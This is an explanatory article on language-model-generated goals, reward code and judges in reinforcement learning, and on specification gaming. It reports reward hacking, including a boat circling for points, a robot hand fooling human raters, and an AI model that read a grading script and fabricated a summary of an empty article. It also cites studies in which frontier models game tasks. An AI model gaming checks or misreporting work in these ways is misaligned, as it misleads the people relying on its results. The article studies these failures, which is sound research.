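# Goals and reward functions written by language models, and what they change about specification gaming

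## Rewards, goals and specification gaming

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number produced by a rule called the reward function, which defines the task during training. Engineers have usually written this rule by hand for each task. Since 2023, researchers have given more of this work to language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text. A language model can propose a goal in a sentence, write a reward function for it and judge whether an agent has reached it. This allows an agent to practise far more goals than anyone could specify by hand. It also changes the old problem of agents often earning reward in ways that nobody intended.

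### Reward and return

At each time step the agent observes the *state* of its environment (for a boat in a video game, its position and speed and the boats around it) and picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and the reward function returns a number. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions from states, now usually a neural network, and training adjusts this policy. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end.

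Training does not maximise the next reward but the *return*, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, give the usual definition. In slightly simpler notation it reads

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a delay of ten steps cuts the worth of a reward of 10 to about 3.5.

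Small rewards that recur can outweigh a large one that comes once. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 100. If an agent has to choose between that and a single reward of 50, it gets a higher return by endlessly repeating the actions that earn the small reward.

### The boat that went in circles

OpenAI used CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, to test learning algorithms. Most players take the goal to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the researchers assumed the score would reflect this goal and used it as the reward. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass for when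 they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but still scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

The usual name for this is *specification gaming*, meaning behaviour that satisfies the stated goal or reward but not what its author intended. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had collected around 60 examples when they wrote *Specification gaming* (2020), and *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* turns the idea into a formal condition on pairs of reward functions. The meaning of a related term, *reward hacking*, is less settled. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, note that some writers use it only for exploits during training and others for any exploitation of a scoring rule. In the narrow sense, which is more useful, reward hacking is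 specification gaming that an agent learns in training by exploiting a flaw in the reward, as the boat did.

Designers who want a boat to finish a race may also reward it for hitting targets, often because a reward at the finishing line alone is too rare to learn from. A boat that starts out steering at random may never cross the line, and then all its attempts score the same. Designers therefore add *shaping rewards* for steps along the way, and Krakovna and colleagues read the CoastRunners targets as a reward of this kind. Shaping can change which policy is best, but not if it is "potential-based", meaning roughly that the agent gains reward for moving to a more promising state and loses a matching amount for moving back, so that a closed loop gives no net reward. The CoastRunners targets did not meet this condition, because the boat gained reward on every lap of the lagoon.

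The learning algorithm worked well. A weaker one might never have found the lagoon, and the flaw in the reward would have stayed hidden. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that exact specification can matter more as algorithms improve, and newer evidence on language models fits that view. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings in which a model can score highly by doing something its developers or users did not intend. All the frontier models they tested, which date from 2025, did so at least sometimes in most of the settings. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarise an article whose file was empty. It read the grading script, found that it checked only the format, and made up a summary. The researchers also compared four pairs of open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, and the rate of gaming rose by 32 to 170 per cent. Part of that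 rise may reflect greater ability, since some of the models could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat before the training.

Hand-written rewards in current robotics benchmarks have the same weakness. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, examined the reward functions that come with HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, and the raters (two of the paper's authors) judged all nine unnatural. Because training sometimes produces strange solutions, the researchers also scripted two policies by hand. One hops while facing backward and the other rocks in place, and both earned a comparable reward.

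### A reward for every goal

An agent that only races a boat needs one reward function. To train an agent with many skills, researchers use *goal-conditioned learning*, in which the policy takes the goal as an input alongside the state and each goal g has its own reward function, R_g. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, defines a goal as a pair. The first part is a compact encoding of the goal that the policy acts on, such as a set of coordinates or a sentence turned into a list of numbers. The second is R_g, which measures whether the agent has reached the goal.

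How hard R_g is to write depends on the kind of goal. For a target position, it takes one line, which returns 1 if the distance to the target is below some threshold and 0 otherwise. For "find a red object or a wooden one", R_g has to test whether a scene matches a sentence, and the result can be wrong. Goal-conditioned systems also commonly use *hindsight relabelling*, which takes an attempt that failed at its own goal but achieved another, and trains the agent on it as a success at that other goal. If R_g is faulty, attempts at other goals can then be wrongly relabelled as successes at g.

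The arrangement needs one sound reward function per goal, and even one is a lot of work. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) asked researchers who had trained driving agents how they had designed their rewards. The replies covered eight publications. In all eight cases, the researchers had written a weighted sum of features, then adjusted the weights or changed the features until the learned policy satisfied them. This requires someone who can watch the behaviour and tell what is wrong with it. It also tunes the reward to the situations that person had in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that the same reward may produce undesired behaviour in a new situation, such as a type of terrain the designer never considered.

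Engineers can create many goals with less work by composing them from parts. The survey by Colas and colleagues describes XLand, whose goals are logical formulas over relations such as being near, seeing or holding something. The number of goals is huge, but each combines relations that somebody coded beforehand. *Open-ended learning* requires more than this, because new goals keep appearing during training, and engineers cannot tune a reward by trial and error for a goal that nobody has thought of yet.

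### Agents that set their own goals

An *autotelic* agent, from the Greek words for "self" and "end", generates its own goals and trains itself to reach them. The simplest version only chooses what to practise from a list that engineers supply, while a full version also has to invent the goals and produce the rewards for them. In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) point out that an agent which completely ignored people's needs would be useless and perhaps dangerous. They want agents that choose their own goals but remain open to teaching.

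*Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons for writing goals as sentences. Sentences are abstract, so an agent can count "go to the garden" as done whatever the colour of the sky, whereas a goal given as a photograph would include the sky. Sentences also let an agent combine known words into new goals, though many of those goals are impossible.

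*Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) introduced IMAGINE, the main precursor of the language-model systems. IMAGINE is an agent that uses no pretrained language model. It controls a hand in a simulated two-dimensional world, where each scene contains three objects drawn from 32 types. The hand can move, grasp things, and make animals and plants grow by bringing them supplies. At the end of each episode, a scripted "social partner" describes what the agent did in sentences such as "you grasp red door". The agent drops the "you" and stores the rest as a goal.

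IMAGINE also learns its own reward function from these descriptions. The function is a classifier that takes a final state and a sentence and outputs 1 or 0. It learns from the partner's sentences as positive examples and from known sentences the partner did not use as negative ones.

The agent creates new goals by swapping words. If two known sentences differ in a single word, it treats those two words as interchangeable. For example, knowing "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion" lets it turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree". Applied to all the training goals, this rule produced 136 new sentences. They covered 87.5 per cent of the goals that the researchers had held back for testing, but only 45 per cent of the new sentences described achievable goals. The unachievable ones included "grow red lamp".

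Imagining goals still raised the agent's success rate on held-back goals from 51 per cent to 76 per cent. For example, the agent had been told about growing animals, which accept food or water, but never about growing plants, which need water. At first it brought plants food and water equally often. Its reward function, though, gave a positive reward only when the agent had brought water, and once the agent began to set itself plant-growing goals, it shifted towards bringing water. Practising self-set goals is useful only when, as here, the reward function can identify success correctly before the policy can reliably produce it. The benefit also depended on the quality of the imagined goals. When the researchers mixed in more random strings of words, the gain on held-back goals was no longer statistically significant.

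A learned reward function makes two kinds of mistake. A *false positive* is a reward, or a verdict of success, when the goal was not met. A *false negative* is the absence of a reward when the goal was met. The F1 score combines both into a number that reaches 1 only when there are no mistakes. In a separate test on recorded attempts, the kind of reward function that IMAGINE uses scored 0.98 on goals from its training and 0.64 on goals held back from training, so it was least reliable where the agent was inventing goals. For "grow red lamp", every positive reward is a false positive because lamps do not grow.

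IMAGINE also spent half of its attempts on invented goals, including impossible ones. A common remedy is to choose goals by *learning progress*, the change in an agent's measured success on a goal. If success rises from 20 to 50 per cent between two measurements, learning progress is 0.3. Learning progress is zero for goals the agent always reaches, goals it never reaches, and goals that depend on a coin toss. A rule that selected goals the agent reaches half the time would keep choosing the coin toss for ever. Colas and colleagues note in their survey that many systems use the absolute value of learning progress, so the agent also returns to skills it is losing.

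Measuring progress on each goal separately takes a lot of computation when there are many goals. *MAGELLAN* (2025) instead trains a language-model agent to predict its learning progress, including on goals it has never seen. The agent mastered every goal in a test world called Little-Zoo, where earlier methods failed unless experts supplied a lot of knowledge. Any such scheme still depends on how success is measured. If an agent gets better at triggering false positives on a goal, its measured learning progress will be high, and it will practise that goal more.

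### From intention to behaviour

*Key Concepts in AI Safety: Specification in Machine Learning*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates three levels of specification: the task a designer wants, the proxy objective the designer writes down, and what the system then does. Goals written as sentences add another level, so the intention becomes a goal sentence, then a reward function, then learned behaviour. Suppose somebody wants everything in the kitchen put back where it belongs and writes "tidy the kitchen". The reward function counts the objects that are no longer on the worktop, and the agent learns to sweep them onto the floor. Some of the intended meaning was lost at each step, and the final behaviour alone does not show which step lost the most.

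A language model can do three jobs in this chain. As a *goal generator*, it proposes the sentence the agent should practise next, a job IMAGINE did by swapping words. It can also turn a sentence into a reward, for instance by writing *reward code*, a program that computes the reward. As a *judge*, it reads or watches what the agent did and scores it against the sentence. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT both to propose goals and to judge whether the agent had met them. If the judge's score is the reward, the second and third jobs merge, and the agent is trained to maximise that score. Some systems therefore keep a separate *success check*, which tests whether the goal was met but is not the reward the agent maximises.

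Two different failures can occur between the sentence and the behaviour.

- *Misreading*: the sentence is "bring me the light box", the person means the one that weighs least, and the reward pays for the pale one.
- *Gaming*: the sentence is "put the red block on the blue block", the reward pays for the height of the red block's underside, and the agent turns the red block upside down.

The gaming example is real, and Krakovna and colleagues take it from a 2017 experiment with a robot arm. Both rewards are flawed before training starts, but they differ in what an agent earns by doing exactly what the person wanted. An agent that stacks the red block properly earns its reward, because the block's underside is then high off the table. That reward is based on the right idea but leaves a gap, which the agent has to find, since turning the block upside down also raises its underside. The other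 reward is a misreading of the request, so an agent that fetches the lightest box earns nothing unless that box happens to be pale, and training can go wrong without the agent finding any loophole. The two flaws call for different precautions. Someone who reads the reward code, or tries it on a handful of successes and failures, has a fair chance of catching a misreading before any training. A gap like the one in the block reward is easy to overlook until an agent has exploited it. A reward can have both flaws. Counting objects that have left the worktop is a poor reading of "tidy", and it also lets an agent earn reward by putting the objects on the floor.

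Judges, including human ones, can be gamed too. In another example that Krakovna and colleagues collected, people scored a simulated robot hand on whether it had grasped an object, and the agent learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only seemed to be grasping it. Training reinforced the behavior that produced these false positives. False negatives slow learning and can make a feasible goal look impossible, but they give the agent nothing to exploit. An error rate measured before training can mislead because training can make false positives more common. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 2 in 100 failed attempts by an untrained agent. If those two share some feature that the agent can reproduce, training pushes it to do so, and the judge may end up passing most failures.

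## A kitchen agent whose goals and rewards come from a language model

IMAGINE could only recombine words that its scripted partner had used, and it depended on that partner to describe what it had done. In 2023 Colas and colleagues used ChatGPT for both tasks in a new agent, LMA3 (Language Model Augmented Autotelic Agent). One language model proposes the agent's goals, describes what the agent did and judges whether it succeeded, so LMA3 starts without a list of goals or a reward function written by an engineer. The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is far weaker than current ones, so the error rates are out of date. The design still matters because later systems reuse its parts.

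LMA3 plays CookingWorld, a text-only game. The agent starts in a kitchen with seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients, and an episode lasts 25 steps. At each step it reads a description of its surroundings and picks a command, such as slicing the yellow potato. The game has 143 commands, of which 30 to 50 are available at any moment; the agent cannot cut anything, for example, until it has found the knife.

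Every episode begins in the same kitchen with everything in the same place, and a command always has the same effect, so the agent can store a skill as a fixed list of commands and replay it. This reduced the number of episodes and therefore the cost of calls to ChatGPT. Because the kitchen never changed, the experiment did not test whether a skill would still work if the knife were in a different drawer.

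### One episode, step by step

The agent acts at random in its first episode. For about the next 4,000 episodes, it practises goals drawn at random from those it has already reached. The goal generator is used only after that. Its prompt contains the text of the previous episode and a list of up to 60 goals the agent has reached. The generator has to propose a new goal and choose two to four goals from the list that would achieve it if done in order. In one case, the model proposed a meal of roasted potato slices and fried, diced apple. It split this into dicing and frying the apple, slicing the potato, and cooking the potato in the oven.

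To pursue such a goal, the agent looks up the stored commands for each subgoal and runs them in order. One time in five, it stops the last subgoal at a random point. It fills the remaining steps with random commands, favouring those it has rarely used, so it can discover things the generator never proposed.

After the episode, ChatGPT receives the full text of what happened and lists up to ten goals that the agent reached, whether or not it was pursuing them, with the step at which it reached each one. In this role, ChatGPT is the *relabeller*, which does hindsight relabelling in ordinary language.

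Comparing LMA3 with an earlier agent from several of the same researchers shows what the language model added. In *A Song of Ice and Fire* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), the agent's goals were phrases from the game's own text, such as "a substance called sodium chloride", and a goal counted as reached if the phrase appeared word for word in the description of the room. This check is exact and takes little compute, but it cannot detect that somebody has tidied the kitchen. The paper also found that labelling everything filled the agent's memory with trivial detail and led to fewer interesting discoveries. LMA3's prompt tells the relabeller to be selective, asking for the "most interesting, impressive, novel or creative goals" in the episode.

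A language model may describe things that never happened, so LMA3 calls ChatGPT again as a judge. The judge reads the episode and marks whether, and at which step, the agent reached the generator's goal, each of its subgoals and everything the relabeller named. Worked examples in the prompt include a nonsense goal and an omelette in a game without omelettes, both answered "no". Because the judge reads the whole episode, it can score goals that depend on order, such as bringing the onion to the counter after opening and closing the dishwasher. ELLM, another system from 2023, cannot do this because it compares a goal with a caption of a single moment.

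For each goal sentence the judge accepts, the agent stores the commands from the start of the episode up to the step where it reached the goal. If it already has a sequence for that sentence, it keeps the shorter one. The system learns only by updating this memory. It trains no neural network and maximises no return, so the judge's verdict only decides what gets stored. The agent never searches for behaviour that raises the judge's score, so LMA3 is a mild test of a language model as a source of reward.

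### What the agent learned

In 10,000 episodes, LMA3 collected about 9,000 differently worded goal descriptions. This count treats "take the yellow potato" and "pick up the yellow potato" as two goals, so the researchers also counted the different verbs that began the goals and measured how evenly the goals were spread across them. LMA3's goals were more varied than those of its stripped-down versions on these measures too.

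Nobody wrote a list of goals for LMA3, but much of this variety in what it practised came from eleven sample goals that people wrote for the relabeller's prompt. In one version these were plain, such as roasting a white onion. In the full version the researchers replaced them with more elaborate ones, such as opening three containers or finding out whether there is anything on the key holder. The change produced a lasting increase in the number and variety of goals, and more goals that combined several actions. The goal generator added only a little. Its complex goals were nearly all recipes, which the researchers attributed to the narrowness of a game set in one kitchen.

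To test whether the agent had learned anything people would want, Colas and colleagues wrote 69 test goals with a programmed check for each. These are success checks in the sense of the previous section, since the agent never saw them in training. Most of the goals are simple, such as frying the green apple or opening the dishwasher, and one is to prepare the recipe in the kitchen's cookbook. LMA3 learned to reach a large fraction of the 69 goals. The researchers then ran the checks over every sequence in the agent's memory and relabelled each sequence with the goals it met, without any further play. This raised the success rate to 98 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for an agent trained on the 69 goals with perfect labels. After the relabelling, two of the five full LMA3 runs could also complete the cookbook recipe.

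The agent had therefore done nearly everything on the list, though its memory did not always have the right commands under the right name. Colas and colleagues attribute the gap to the relabeller, which had sometimes described something else that happened in the same episode. A wrong sequence stored under the right name would leave the same gap, and the test cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

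The experiments took 550,000 calls to ChatGPT in total, each of about 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and cost about $4,400. A single run cost about $240. The researchers estimated that training a large neural network to generalise would take around a million episodes and cost about $22,400 per run.

### How often the judge was wrong

Colas and colleagues compared the judge's labels with human labels on 100 trajectories (records of what the agent did). People labelled 56 as successes and 44 as failures. The judge missed 9 per cent of the successes and passed 9 per cent of the failures, which must mean five false negatives and four false positives.

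With only 4 cases out of 44, a standard 95 per cent interval runs from about 4 to 21 per cent, so the true false-positive rate could be less than half the published figure or more than twice as high. Even pooling all 100 cases leaves a wide range. For comparison, *ANCHOR* (2026), a method for generating training data for agents that operate a computer's graphical interface, used a model-based verifier that agreed with people on 87 of 100 trajectories, with a 95 per cent interval of 79.0 to 92.2 per cent.

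A 9 per cent error rate also does not mean that 91 per cent of the skills in the agent's memory are real. That share depends on how often the agent truly succeeds. Suppose it makes 1,000 attempts at hard goals and 50 of them succeed. The judge passes 91 per cent of those 50, which is about 46. It also passes 9 per cent of the 950 failures, which is about 86. Of roughly 131 attempts that it calls successes, only 35 per cent are genuine. In general, if p is the true success rate and f the false-positive rate, and the judge recognises 91 per cent of real successes, the genuine share is

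0.91p / (0.91p + f(1 − p)).

The table gives this share for the measured false-positive rate and for both ends of the interval.

| True success rate | f = 4% | f = 9% | f = 21% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 54% | 35% | 19% |
| 20% | 85% | 72% | 52% |
| 50% | 96% | 91% | 81% |

The top row matters most for open-ended learning, because the agent seldom reaches a new goal. LMA3 was probably in a better position for many of its goals, because its relabeller starts from what happened in the episode. Most of the relabeller's suggestions should therefore be true before the judge sees them. The generator's ambitious recipes are closer to the top row. Colas and colleagues give one pair of error rates for all goals together, but the judge may be more reliable on some kinds of goal than on others. The judge also does not check the relabeller independently, because both are the same model reading the same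 text and are likely to misunderstand it in the same way.

For some goals, there is also no clear right answer about whether the agent achieved them. LMA3's collection includes wasting food, hiding an object and *aiming* to use all three types of potato. A judge can tell from the text whether the potatoes went into the dish, but not what the agent was aiming to do.

A larger comparison from 2025, *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), found worse results for model-based judges. It tested 12 of them against expert labels for 1,302 attempts by web agents, which are language models that operate a browser. The most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8 per cent. Precision here is the share of judged successes that are genuine, as in the table above. The programmed checks that came with the web tasks had a precision of 83.8 per cent but detected only 55.9 per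 cent of the real successes, because they did not cover every valid way of doing a task. Using such checks as a source of reward would give an agent less to exploit but would leave many good attempts unrewarded.

Human labels are not a perfect standard either. A second annotator relabelled part of that collection and agreed with the original labels in 89.3 per cent of cases. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports a stricter test, in which an expert rechecked 30 attempts that the original annotators had passed and rejected eight. In one rejected attempt, the agent was supposed to find an item pictured with a desktop screenshot but opened a listing with a phone screenshot. If people make mistakes like this, it is hard to establish that a judge with 9 per cent errors is better than one with 12 per cent.

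### Whether the shortest sequence favours mistakes

LMA3's memory may make some of the judge's mistakes permanent. I infer this from the design; Colas and colleagues did not measure it.

Suppose a goal needs at least eight commands. If the judge wrongly accepts a sequence of six, the agent stores it, and no real success can replace it, because every real success is longer. If the false success had ten commands instead, the agent would replace it as soon as it reached the goal in eight.

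Repeated attempts make a lasting mistake more likely. If the judge had an independent 9 per cent chance of accepting each failed attempt as a success, the chance of it accepting at least one of 20 failures would be 1 − 0.91²⁰, or about 85 per cent. That figure is probably too high for most goals, since the judge's errors are unlikely to be independent. It may always be right about slicing an apple but usually wrong about a vaguer goal. A false success also does lasting damage only if it is shorter than any real one.

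Timing errors could do the same harm. In an example the researchers wrote for the relabeller's prompt, a player takes a potato at step 84 and slices it at step 85, but the sample answer gives step 84 for the slicing. If the relabeller copies this error and the agent ends its stored sequence at the stated step, the skill stops before the potato is sliced. This version would then take precedence in the memory because it is one command shorter. The matching example in the judge's prompt gives the correct step, so the result would depend on whether the agent uses the relabeller's step number or the judge's.

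LMA3 could reach a large fraction of the 69 test goals even before the programmed checks reorganised its memory, which suggests that the problem was limited for simple actions. This result is weak evidence about the other goals. For those, Colas and colleagues tested mastery on samples of 200 discovered goals and used the same judge to score the results. The kitchen never changes, so replaying a false success produces nearly the same text as before, and the researchers set the judge to give its most likely answer each time. A mistake that got into the memory would therefore probably pass again and count as a mastered skill. A second judge, or a few hundred human labels on stored skills, would have been more informative.

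### Relabelling after LMA3

Relabelling has become a common way to make use of failed attempts, and newer systems do more to keep out false labels. Some still ask the model a leading question. *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* (2025) asks which instruction a trajectory is following, which presupposes that there is one. The method then keeps a suggested instruction only if the agent's estimated value for it is higher than for the original. Because this filter relies on the agent's own value estimates, a wrong label could pass it.

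*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains robot policies that take camera images and an instruction and produce movements. The training algorithm compares a group of attempts at the same instruction, so the robot learns nothing if they all fail. In one task, the robot should put a green container in a bowl but puts a roll of tape there instead. A vision-language model, which can process images as well as text, is given the video and a list of the objects in the scene. It names what the robot did, which becomes the new instruction, or declines by answering "Nothing" if the robot only moved about. A separate query to the same model then scores every attempt in the group against the new instruction as a success (1), a failure (0) or unsure (0.5).

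Removing the object list, the "Nothing" answer or the "unsure" answer slowed learning. Without "Nothing", idle movements became false examples of success. On a real robot arm, the full method raised success at the container task from zero to 56 per cent in 160 attempts, against 22 per cent without relabelling. A person scored this task, so the vision-language model's errors could slow the robot's learning but could not inflate the result. Learning also depended on correct labels. In a simulated task of closing a microwave, success fell from 94 per cent to zero when the researchers shuffled the new instructions among groups of attempts.

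*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) measured how many false labels get through when a language agent's failed attempts are relabelled with new requests. An agent asked to find a supplier below a price limit may compare seven and choose one just above it. The attempt fails the original request but is a sound example of comparing suppliers. One language model writes a new request that the record satisfies, and a second model, from a different developer, has to agree. Three human annotators checked samples of the accepted pairs. On web tasks, they found 5.9 per cent invalid with a single judge, 4.4 per cent when one model judged twice, and 2.9 per cent with two different models. These results fit the suspicion that a model is a poor check on itself, but the samples are small, with 10 errors in 169 pairs for the single judge and 4 in 137 for the two different models.

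Dropping the requirement that the judges be confident made a larger difference, raising the share of invalid labels to 15 per cent. Relabelling still helped. A small open model trained only on successful attempts solved 17.8 per cent of the held-out web tasks, compared with 26.5 per cent when relabelled failures were added and 22.3 per cent when the noisier labels were used. The web tasks had their own success checks, so these gains were measured independently of the judges that accepted the labels. Ding's pipeline was also cheaper than LMA3, processing 3,000 failures for $2.98, about a tenth of a cent each, while LMA3 cost over two cents an episode.

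### Goals as code and a curriculum that predicts progress

LMA3 did not track its performance on each goal, which Colas and colleagues named as something to improve. In *Autotelic LLM-Based Exploration for Goal-Conditioned RL* (Pourcel, Carta and colleagues, 2024), a language model writes each goal as reward code, taking into account estimates of how difficult and learnable goals are, and a single agent practises the goals according to learning progress. In preliminary experiments, a higher share of the generated goals was learnable than with an adapted version of OMNI-EPIC, a system that writes whole tasks as code.

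A reward program applies the same rule to every attempt, which removes one weakness of LMA3's judge. But if the rule is wrong, the program repeats the error every time, and the goal's learnability does not reveal it. For example, an agent could easily learn to satisfy a program that is meant to reward tidying but only checks whether the agent is holding a knife.

*MAGELLAN* deals only with the choice of what to practise. It adds a small network to a language model, trained on the agent's recent successes and failures, that estimates the probability C(g) of success at any goal g. Learning progress is then the absolute difference between the current estimate and the one that an older copy of the network gives:

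|C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|.

The agent usually picks goals in proportion to this number and sometimes picks at random. Because the language model represents similar sentences in similar ways, practice at growing one plant also updates the estimate for growing another.

This choice is hard in Little-Zoo, the test world. The researchers drew 25,000 goals from about 20 million combinations of an instruction and a set of objects. Of these goals, 80 per cent were impossible and only 0.1 per cent involved growing a carnivore. To grow a lion, the agent must use water to grow a plant, feed the plant to a herbivore, and feed the herbivore to the lion. MAGELLAN's agent learned to succeed at least 90 per cent of the time in every category of possible goal. A version that used groups of goals sorted by experts learned faster, mainly because it could easily avoid the one group that contained all the impossible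 goals. On goals it had never practised, MAGELLAN's estimates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately.

These results depend on an error-free success signal, which Little-Zoo provides by determining itself whether the agent has reached a goal. With a judge like LMA3's, a rise in false positives could again be mistaken for progress.

In *HERAKLES*, Carta, Gaven and colleagues (2025) improve on LMA3's deliberately crude memory of fixed commands. A language model combines skills that a small neural network can already perform to reach a harder goal. The small network then trains on the whole sequence until it can reach that goal directly, and the new skill can be used as a step towards other goals. Unlike LMA3's stored lists, these skills respond to what the agent sees, so they can work in a world that changes from one episode to the next.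 The researchers tested the method in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They took the goals and their reward functions as given.

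## Rewards from matching a sentence to a caption or an image

LMA3 called its judge once per episode. An agent that trains a neural network usually needs a reward at every step, often for millions of steps, and calling a large model each time would be slow and expensive. A cheaper method converts the goal sentence and a description or picture of the current state into two vectors (lists of numbers), and uses the similarity of the vectors as the reward.

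### The similarity score

An *encoder* is a neural network that turns text or an image into a vector, its *embedding*. Training gives items with related meanings similar embeddings. If g is the embedding of the goal and s that of the state, their cosine similarity is

cos(g, s) = (g · s) / (‖g‖ ‖s‖),

where g · s multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results, and ‖g‖ is the length of g. The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A system can use it directly as the reward, or give a reward only when it passes a threshold.

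Suppose an embedding had just three numbers, standing for cows, milking and position. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, without such neat meanings. The goal "milk the cow" might be (3, 2, 0).

| Caption of what happened | Embedding | Similarity to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| You milk the cow | (3, 2, 0) | 1.00 |
| You stand next to the cow | (3, 0, 1) | 0.79 |
| You fill the bucket | (0, 2, 1) | 0.50 |

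With a threshold of 0.7, standing next to the cow earns a reward, which is a false positive. Filling the bucket earns nothing, even though the agent has milked the cow, because the caption describes this in different words. No threshold gets both cases right, because standing next to the cow scores higher than filling the bucket. Standing next to the cow is also easier than milking it, so the agent would discover that behavior first during training.

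### ELLM: goals from a language model, rewards from captions

Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, introduced ELLM (Exploring with Large Language Models), which gives an agent sensible things to practise before it has a task. They tested it in Crafter, the Minecraft-like game. A hand-written program describes what the agent can see, what it is carrying and whether it is hungry or hurt. Codex, an OpenAI language model, is given this description and suggests goals such as "chop tree". Another program captions the agent's latest action, and SentenceBERT, a small text encoder, embeds the caption and the goals. The reward is the similarity between the caption and the closest goal, or 0 if that similarity does not exceed a threshold. Each goal earns a reward only once per episode. When the researchers dropped this rule,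 the agent kept repeating a few easy goals.

The researchers made exploration harder by replacing Crafter's all-purpose "do" action with pairs of verbs and nouns. This raised the number of actions from 17 to 260 and allowed nonsensical ones such as drinking a furnace. Of the goals that Codex suggested, 64.9 per cent were sensible and achievable. Another 13.6 per cent did not fit the situation, 16.4 per cent defied common sense ("mine grass") and 5 per cent were impossible in the game. ELLM's agent unlocked about six of the game's achievements per episode. An agent with exact rewards for sensible goals unlocked nine, and agents that only sought novelty unlocked fewer than three.

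These results only weakly test similarity as a reward, because the captions used the same short phrases as the goals, such as "chop tree". The captions also recorded what the agent attempted, even when it failed, so it could occasionally earn a reward for mining stone by trying to mine a stone in front of it without a pickaxe.

In a harder test, Du and colleagues trained a captioner on 847 human and 900 synthetic descriptions, written as full sentences such as "You built a sword out of wood". The reward based on these captions missed 11 per cent of achievements on average and often gave false positives when two goals shared a word. Chopping grass never earned the reward for "chop grass", because people had described the result, collecting a sapling, rather than the action. Chopping a tree usually did earn that reward.

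ELLM's performance dropped with the learned captioner but was still fairly good. However, the researchers captioned only actions that had succeeded, and the captioner could not have determined which ones those were. It could therefore mistake one achievement for another, but its errors could not reward an agent for doing nothing.

The captioner also limits which goals the system can reward, because the reward can only reflect differences that appear in the captions. The hand-written descriptions of Crafter listed the kinds of object in view but not their number or arrangement. One of the later test tasks was to plant two plants in a row, and Du and colleagues note that even a highly skilled ELLM agent could not have learned it beforehand, because the captioner could not describe a row. If Codex had suggested "plant a row of saplings", the caption "place plant" might well have passed the threshold,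 and the agent would then have been rewarded for planting a single sapling.

The researchers also tested ELLM in Housekeep, where a simulated robot must put away five misplaced objects. The language model answered yes or no to whether each object belonged in each possible place, and the robot earned rewards for following those answers. The model correctly rejected 88 to 94 per cent of the wrong places but accepted only 50 to 88 per cent of the right ones, judged against placements chosen by people. ELLM beat the novelty-seeking agents in three of the four rooms, and did best in the two rooms where the model accepted more of the right places. The simulator reported where every object was, so most of the error came from the model's goals. Some answers counted as errors were reasonable, such as putting a vase on the living-room table.

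### CLIP: comparing the sentence with a picture

CLIP makes the captioner unnecessary. It has one encoder for text and one for images, trained on captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption have similar embeddings. Adding a goal then requires embedding only one more sentence, and *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) used CLIP to train a single agent on thousands of goals.

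In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) rewarded a simulated humanoid robot only for the similarity between a camera image and a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". They measured the similarity with CLIP and did not train it any further for the task, which is what "zero-shot" means. A single rater counted an attempt as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half the time. The robot succeeded in every attempt at five of the eight poses: kneeling, standing up, raising its arms, sitting in the lotus position and doing the splits. It put its hands on its hips in 64 per cent of attempts and never managed to cross its arms or stand on one leg.

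Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP could not distinguish crossed arms or hands on hips from ordinary standing. The robot may be unable to stand on one leg because its feet are round.

The rewards also depended on the graphics. The robot knelt successfully in 36 per cent of attempts with the simulator's original appearance, 91 per cent with more realistic textures, and 100 per cent when the camera angle was also improved. Only the largest of four CLIP models produced any successful kneeling. Agreement between the reward and human labels improved steadily with model size, so it was little help in predicting the model size at which training would start to work.

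Part of an image's embedding reflects things unrelated to the goal, such as the background. To reduce their influence, the researchers added a neutral sentence, "a humanoid robot", and drew a line L through its embedding and that of the goal. With all embeddings scaled to length 1, the reward becomes

R = 1 − ½‖α·proj(s) + (1 − α)s − g‖²,

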